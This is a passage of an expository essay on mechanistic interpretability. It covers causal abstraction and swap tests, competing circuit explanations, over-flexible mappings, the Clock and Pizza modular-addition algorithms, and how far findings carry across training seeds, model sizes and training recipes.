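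But we can't tell from compression alone which patterns a network uses. Suppose we give the three-digit network an extra hidden unit that copies a but has no outgoing connections. A very short rule describes the unit's activations, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test, but it doesn't affect the output. To find out whether a pattern affects the output, we have to intervene on it.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

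At least two algorithms with one intermediate step solve the three-digit task. The *a+b algorithm* adds the first two digits, then adds the third, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2. The *b+c algorithm* adds the last two digits, then adds the first, and applies the same check. They give the same output for all eight inputs, so you can't tell from a network's behaviour which one it uses.

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for deciding this by experiment. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always have matching effects. The usual test works as follows:

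1. Propose an algorithm and pick one of its intermediate variables, such as a + b.
2. Propose a *mapping* that specifies which activations hold this variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the *base* and the *source*, and save the activations.
4. Run the base again, but replace the activations that hold the variable with those from the source, then let the run finish.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the outputs agree.
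6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose the base is (1,0,0) and the source is (0,1,1). In the a+b algorithm, a unit holding a + b would take the value 0 + 1 = 1 from the source. Adding the base's third digit, 0, makes 1, so the swap should give an output of 0. In the b+c algorithm, a unit holding b + c would take the value 1 + 1 = 2 from the source. Adding the base's first digit, 1, makes 3, so the swap should give an output of 1.

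There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of inputs, and the algorithms predict different outputs for 24 of them. A unit that holds a + b would agree with the b + c algorithm on the other 40, or 62.5%, so a score well above zero is only weak evidence for the b + c algorithm.

In the three-digit network, neither p nor q holds a + b, but together they do:

a + b = (2p + q − 4)/3

c = (p + 2q − 5)/3

The mapping converts p and q into these two quantities, swaps a + b, and converts back. For the pair above, a + b is 1 in both inputs, so p and q stay the same and the output is 0, as the a+b algorithm predicts. The output matches that algorithm's prediction for all 64 pairs. No mapping of p and q can make the b+c algorithm pass, because the inputs 100 and 010 produce the same p and q, and the b+c algorithm must sometimes distinguish them.

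A single swap can match the wrong algorithm by coincidence. If we copy only q from the source, its value rises from 1 to 3 and the output becomes 1, just as it would if q held b + c. But with (0,1,0) as the source, copying q gives 0, while the b + c algorithm again predicts 1.

Trained networks also spread variables over several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find sets of individual units that held these results. They did find the results after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes, each a weighted sum of the old ones. So a short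 algorithm describes this network, but the algorithm's intermediate results don't correspond to separate sets of units.

### Many accounts of one network

Dennett's Jones and Brown see different patterns because they balance simplicity and accuracy differently. Explanations can also conflict when they have the same purpose and meet the same standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

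They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the two-digit odd-or-even task, then tried two common ways of explaining it. In the first, they deleted units and connections in every possible combination and kept each *perfect circuit*, a remaining part that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND (both inputs are 1) or OR (at least one is). In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for activations that passed the swap test perfectly.

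There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The swap test allowed another 159 mappings, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

A unit can be read in several ways because its activations don't come with labels. If a unit holds x + y for binary inputs x and y, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if any value above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The rest of the network rules out some readings, but in these experiments it always left more than one.

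Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

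Some of this variety may matter little, because the method counts two circuits as different even if one only adds a connection that makes no difference. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out too, but also consider that explanations may not need to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

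That comparison is reassuring only if the competing explanations make the same predictions. Two accounts of a network can agree on every test so far and still disagree about what will happen on a new input or after a repair. Researchers can then run the test that separates them, but only for accounts they have thought of, and the number of possible tests grows quickly with the size of the network. The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that fully understanding a network's circuits can, in the worst case, take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units.

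Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold instead that each network has a single ideal explanation of how it behaves on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structure it has learned. They say a good explanation must match the network layer by layer, not only in its outputs. This standard would rule out many of the 45,543 readings if researchers knew the ideal explanation, but they have to find it with the same kinds of experiments.

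Results from language models suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy networks, though its size varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Other subsets that could do the same job were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup components that do more when researchers disable the main ones, which makes it hard to define a single circuit. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a standard method can find a markedly different circuit when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

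### When the mapping does the work

The swap test is also weak because it doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that meets some mild conditions. The network must perform the task and have room for the algorithm's steps. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every possible output.

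Under these conditions, the mapping can identify the base and the source from their activations, compute the output the algorithm requires, and supply activations that produce it, whether or not the network implements the algorithm. The three-digit network avoids this problem only because 100 and 010 have the same values of p and q.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be found in practice. They returned to the task with two pairs of objects, using a network with hidden layers of 16 units. The expected algorithm fitted well in the early layers but much worse in the third when the mappings were rotations. It fitted almost perfectly in every layer when the mapping was itself a neural network. More worryingly, mappings of this kind reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

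Sutter and colleagues got an even starker result with language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete a text in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. At every model size, this algorithm scored 100% on untrained models, which cannot do the task. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network uses an algorithm, unless something limits the mapping.

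One could allow only *linear* mappings, which use weighted sums, as the formulas for a + b and c do. In the model with 410 million weights, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Some small networks seem to store information in ways that no linear mapping can capture, so this restriction may miss real variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also allows only linear mappings and limits how much they can magnify their inputs.

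A more general approach is to count the mapping as part of the explanation. *Really Real Patterns* (2022), a reply to Dennett, proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can interpret the system as having it. The formulas for a + b and c are short, but a mapping that has to solve the task itself is long and contains most of the supposed explanation. A longer mapping can fit better, so there is again a tradeoff between length and accuracy.

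Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a very complicated mapping gives real control over a network, and that the network can be said to implement the algorithm. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation, because a mapping that is foreign to how the network works is unlikely to predict what it will do on untested inputs. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. Their mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Test inputs therefore need to differ in kind from those used to find the mapping.

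Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that restricting mappings to linear ones is not enough. They trained a linear mapping on Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion weights, for a rule that English doesn't have: a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The swap test still suggested that the model had a variable for this rule, because the mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. Moving along one changes whether the subject looks masculine or feminine, and moving along the other changes whether the next verb is singular or plural. The mapping used the difference in gender between base and source to push the activations along the verb direction.

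The same thing can happen with a more plausible algorithm. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1. Sutter and colleagues looked for this carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Replacing the carried 1 in 27 + 64 (the base) with the carried 0 from 18 + 11 (the source) should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping succeeded.

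They then removed the two directions that the mapping used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which is strong evidence that it hardly needed them. This isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues note. By contrast, if we fix a + b at zero in the three-digit network, it can never output 1. Combining the two interventions is useful because swapping a variable tests whether it can change the output, while removing it tests whether the network relies on it.

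### Why a gas is easier

Gases are an example of a higher-level description that works well. An engineer can predict a lot about a gas from its temperature, pressure and volume alone. If the volume halves and the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, wherever the individual molecules are.

This works because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable. Swapping two of them does not change the pressure, and collisions soon erase the effects of where each one has been. An average over an enormous number of molecules therefore loses almost nothing that an engineer cares about.

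Lillicrap and Kording, who doubt that capable networks can have short descriptions, warn against expecting the same of brains. Each brain cell may be unique, and its memory may go back to the animal's birth. A trained network's weights are not interchangeable like molecules either, because they store what the network has learned. Swapping p's weights for a and c makes the three-digit network wrongly output 0 for 110. The wide random networks on which cumulant propagation works are more like a gas, because their weights are untrained.

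The difference removes one reason to expect a useful middle level in trained networks, but they may still have one. Interchangeable parts are enough to produce such a level, but they aren't required. In the Game of Life, misplacing a single glider could ruin the chess computer, yet we can still predict its moves by thinking about chess. An engineer would have designed that computer, whereas nobody designs a trained network's method. But the network that compares pairs of objects shows that training can also produce a middle level, at least for a simple task.

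Lillicrap and Kording suggest that with the right middle level of description, an "intermediate language", programmers could write a powerful network without training it. In 2019 they knew of no such language for networks that recognise images or play Go. Astra has since written a network that plays Breakout, but Breakout needs only a few rules.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes, more optimistically, that a mathematical theory of training could establish when features and circuits form, as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from its molecules. The paper also notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

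## One network copied many times, and networks in general

An explanation can be short, accurate and at a useful level but still be true of only one network. Generality was the third of Levins's aims, and copying a network exactly doesn't make an explanation of it more general.

Suppose three in ten training runs of some design produce a network that makes a particular mistake. Someone who trains one network and runs a thousand copies of it will find the mistake in all of them or in none. Either result is a poor guide to the next training run, because all thousand copies come from a single run.

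Some people need to understand only one network. A hospital that relies on a single network to read scans is like Levins's fishery biologists, who gave up generality to forecast one stock. But developers keep replacing their networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, which said that if findings did not carry over between networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

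Trott argues that even if automated tools could explain each new network from scratch, people would still need a theory to make sense of all the results. Automated tools also can't explain a network that nobody has trained yet.

### Actual networks and possible ones

Matthewson and Weisberg distinguish two kinds of generality: applying to many systems that exist and applying to many that could exist. Making a model more precise affects the two differently. Narrowing the claim about the number of fish in a lake from 900–1,100 to 950–1,050 always rules out some possible lakes, such as one with 920 fish, but it rules out actual lakes only if a real lake's fish count falls in the discarded part of the range.

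Possible systems may sound like a philosopher's concern, but the network that a developer will train next year is only a possible network today.

A list of one network's exact weights describes that network as precisely as possible, but it applies to almost no other network. It doesn't apply to the same network with its hidden units in a different order, and a layer of 256 units has about 10^507 possible orders. The description "it counts the ones in the first two digits, adds the third and checks whether the total is at least 2" applies to every reordering of the three-digit network and to many networks with quite different weights.

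The more similar trained networks are, the less generality a detailed explanation of one of them loses in practice. Researchers can find out how similar they are only by comparing them.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, an early comparison, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition with 59 numbers. Their results suggested that networks can learn different methods for even a very simple task. The two methods they reported are easier to picture on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

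Some networks seemed to use what Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm, which treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

Other networks used the *Pizza* algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause errors. The networks compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong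 and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

Small changes in design affected which method a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks that always attended equally to both numbers tended to learn the Pizza. Widening the network moved the point at which one method gave way to the other. Both methods reached perfect accuracy, so a researcher who explained one network and assumed that similar ones worked the same way could not have discovered the mistake from their test scores. About two thirds of the one-layer networks failed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, so perhaps neither algorithm describes them.

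In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there were two methods. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined related neurons in groups instead of one at a time. In the designs that supposedly produce Clocks and Pizzas, the first layer arranged the inputs in the same disc, which matches the Pizza. They found this disc even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A design that receives the two numbers side by side arranged them on a torus, the surface of a ring. Since the disc is a flattened version of this torus, they count all four designs as one family.

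*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared method more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of the networks, a group of neurons responds to numbers about 4 apart. Other groups respond to numbers at other spacings, and the right answer is the number that best fits the responses of all the groups.

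So whether a finding applies to other networks depends partly on how abstractly it is described. The abstract account covers more networks but predicts less about each. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. An account that treats the two as the same does not predict this difference. All of these results concern modular addition, so they can't show how similar larger networks are to each other.

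### The same language model, trained ten times

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to five existing ones, which gave ten runs of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their training seed.

Runs of the same size got similar scores on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If there are four options and each network picks them equally often, chance agreement is 25%. A kappa of 0.5 then means that two networks agree on that 25% plus half of the remaining 75%, which is 62.5% of the questions, and disagree on more than a third. As with Lorenz's weather,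 the average is much easier to predict than the details, which here are the individual answers.

Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and their error had jumped during training. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have a one in five chance of studying an outlier without knowing it.

Trott compared nine seeds at each of four sizes from the same family of models to see whether the same internal parts form in each. He looked at *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, focusing on those that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. Their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their location was much less consistent.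 In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on them.

Other comparisons found similar results. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small model shared their large-scale structure throughout training, and differed most after their responses to different kinds of text had begun to diverge. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the most important of these heads are in different layers depending on the seed.

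Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level because it describes an accident of one training run. They also warn that in some settings even the high-level mechanism varies between runs, which affects how the networks handle unusual cases. A higher-level explanation is therefore not guaranteed to hold across runs, and it may fail on the inputs that a safety team most wants to predict.

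Differences between separately designed models are larger. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses an index from 0 to 1 to measure how similar the activations of several language models are. The index was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper infers that findings about how models process their input should carry over from one model to another, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. This prediction is based on similarity, not on a test of any particular finding, and the paper also reports that some shared features had no effect on the answers.

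Comparing features between networks is also difficult because the list of features varies even for one network. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), sparse autoencoders retrained with a new seed recovered 91.8% of a list of 512 features but only 54.5% of a list of 32,768. Two networks might therefore be the same even if their long lists matched on only half of their features.

Researchers have also studied a narrow range of networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the vast majority of research has covered three families of models, and calls it an open question how far the findings apply to other families.

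### Explaining the training instead of the trained network

Lillicrap and Kording suggest achieving generality without comparing trained networks, by explaining a network through its architecture, its training data, the error that training reduces and the rule that adjusts the weights. All of these except the data can be written in a few pages that people can understand. Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone with only the architecture and weights could do little with them beyond the task the network already performs, whereas someone who knows how it was trained can change the method and build something else.

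Biderman and colleagues argue similarly for studying training, because an account of how training works applies to every network it produces. Such accounts already support some predictions. Early in training, language models mostly reflect the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then triples, and this order holds across model sizes and architectures. Researchers also predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did.

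A network's training history can also explain things that its final weights do not. Some neurons in image networks respond to only one class of object. Biderman and colleagues recount that these neurons, once seen as a promising place to start an explanation, turned out to be left over from early training and to make the networks perform worse.

But the recipe leaves out much of what people want to know about a particular network. Two of the language models that van der Wal and colleagues trained can share a recipe and still disagree on a third of the questions, so the recipe alone can't explain either model's answers. Adding the seed would help only someone willing to repeat the whole training. Lillicrap and Kording also admit that nobody can convey the contents of a huge training set in a way another person would understand. The data contain the same incompressible facts that make the weights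 hard to describe.

Forecasts from the training recipe work best for averages. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, and researchers have begun to forecast some test scores too, according to Biderman and colleagues. Predicting biases or safety-related behaviour is still mostly a goal. Without training a large model, nobody can yet tell reliably which passages it will memorise.

People sometimes confuse explaining one network with explaining networks in general. Suppose someone asks which training examples are responsible for a chatbot's answer. They may want to know whether networks trained without those examples would usually answer differently, which matters more for designing the next network. Or they may want to know how the examples affected this particular network, which matters more for repairing it. Biderman and colleagues point out that the two answers can differ, partly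 because examples have more influence the later they come in training.

### Small networks as stand-ins for large ones

Most of the evidence about what recurs across networks comes from small ones, because researchers can train many of them. This evidence may be hard to apply to larger networks. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (2025), the philosopher Collin Rice argues that the more closely scientists tie a model to the experiments they can perform, the harder it usually becomes to apply the model elsewhere.

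One of his examples is a study of how many eggs a beetle should lay on a single seed, where the larvae will compete for food. The biologist Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments on one population and compared the results with several models. This tied the models closely to measurements but made them hard to apply to other species. The statistician R. A. Fisher instead derived a theorem about natural selection that applies to any population, but he admitted that biologists would always lack the data to calculate the changes under way in a particular population.

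This differs from the tradeoff between precision and generality, because scientists can apply a model to systems that it doesn't describe accurately. For example, they use the ideal gas law for gases that don't meet its assumptions. Rice also stresses that his tradeoff is only a tendency. In some materials, physicists can measure intermediate-scale quantities that are stable and hardly depend on the finer details. A model built on these quantities is both easy to test and widely applicable.

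Researchers can train hundreds of small networks on modular addition and run each on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, but the results may not describe how a large model does similar sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, which uses the same base-10 mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August as it does for ordinary addition. Someone who had studied the small networks might have wrongly expected one mechanism that adds modulo 12 for months and another that adds modulo 7 for weekdays.

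Memorisation shows the tradeoff more directly. According to Biderman and colleagues, a partly trained version of a large model predicts what the finished model will memorise better than a smaller, fully trained model does, but it takes more computation to produce. Similarly, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among models with 410 million weights and none like them among the 40 smaller models they compared, so the experiments that took less computation gave no indication of these outliers.

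Scaling laws are more like Rice's materials, because researchers can measure them on small networks and apply them to much larger ones. The timing of Trott's attention heads may also carry over to larger networks, though he tested it only up to 410 million weights. Small networks seem to be a good guide to averages and the order in which abilities appear in larger ones, but a poor guide to particular mechanisms and rare failures.

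### Producing variation on purpose

Networks still have an advantage here, because researchers can produce variation by retraining a network and changing only the seed, the data or one part of the design, while ecologists have to look for it. Zhong and colleagues gradually adjusted the strength of attention and saw where one algorithm replaced the other. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed when a language model developed its internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that this development caused a later jump in its grammatical ability.

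Retraining also lets researchers study possible networks as well as existing ones. Trott notes that the models people can download are not a representative sample of those that could exist, because developers made them for particular research or commercial purposes. Researchers can sample the networks that one design can produce by training it from many seeds, but they learn nothing from this about designs that nobody has tried.

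The obstacle is cost. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of limited computing power. They mention an earlier project that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, but did not release the versions saved during training. We can estimate the bills by assuming that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, on chips that do 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour:

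| Weights | Tokens of training text | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 300 billion | $50 | $500 |
| 410 million | 300 billion | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 7 billion | 210 billion | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| 700 billion (hypothetical) | 21 trillion | $180 million | $1.8 billion |

These figures are rough and leave out staff and failed attempts. They suggest that a university group could train ten models with a few hundred million weights each, and a well-funded laboratory could train ten with several billion each. For the largest models, even a second run is hard to justify.

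Ten runs may not be enough either. If one training run in ten produces a hidden fault, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten runs will produce it. Resuming from a version saved halfway through training halves the computation needed for each extra run, but the event that made the difference may have happened before that version was saved, as with Lenski's bacteria.
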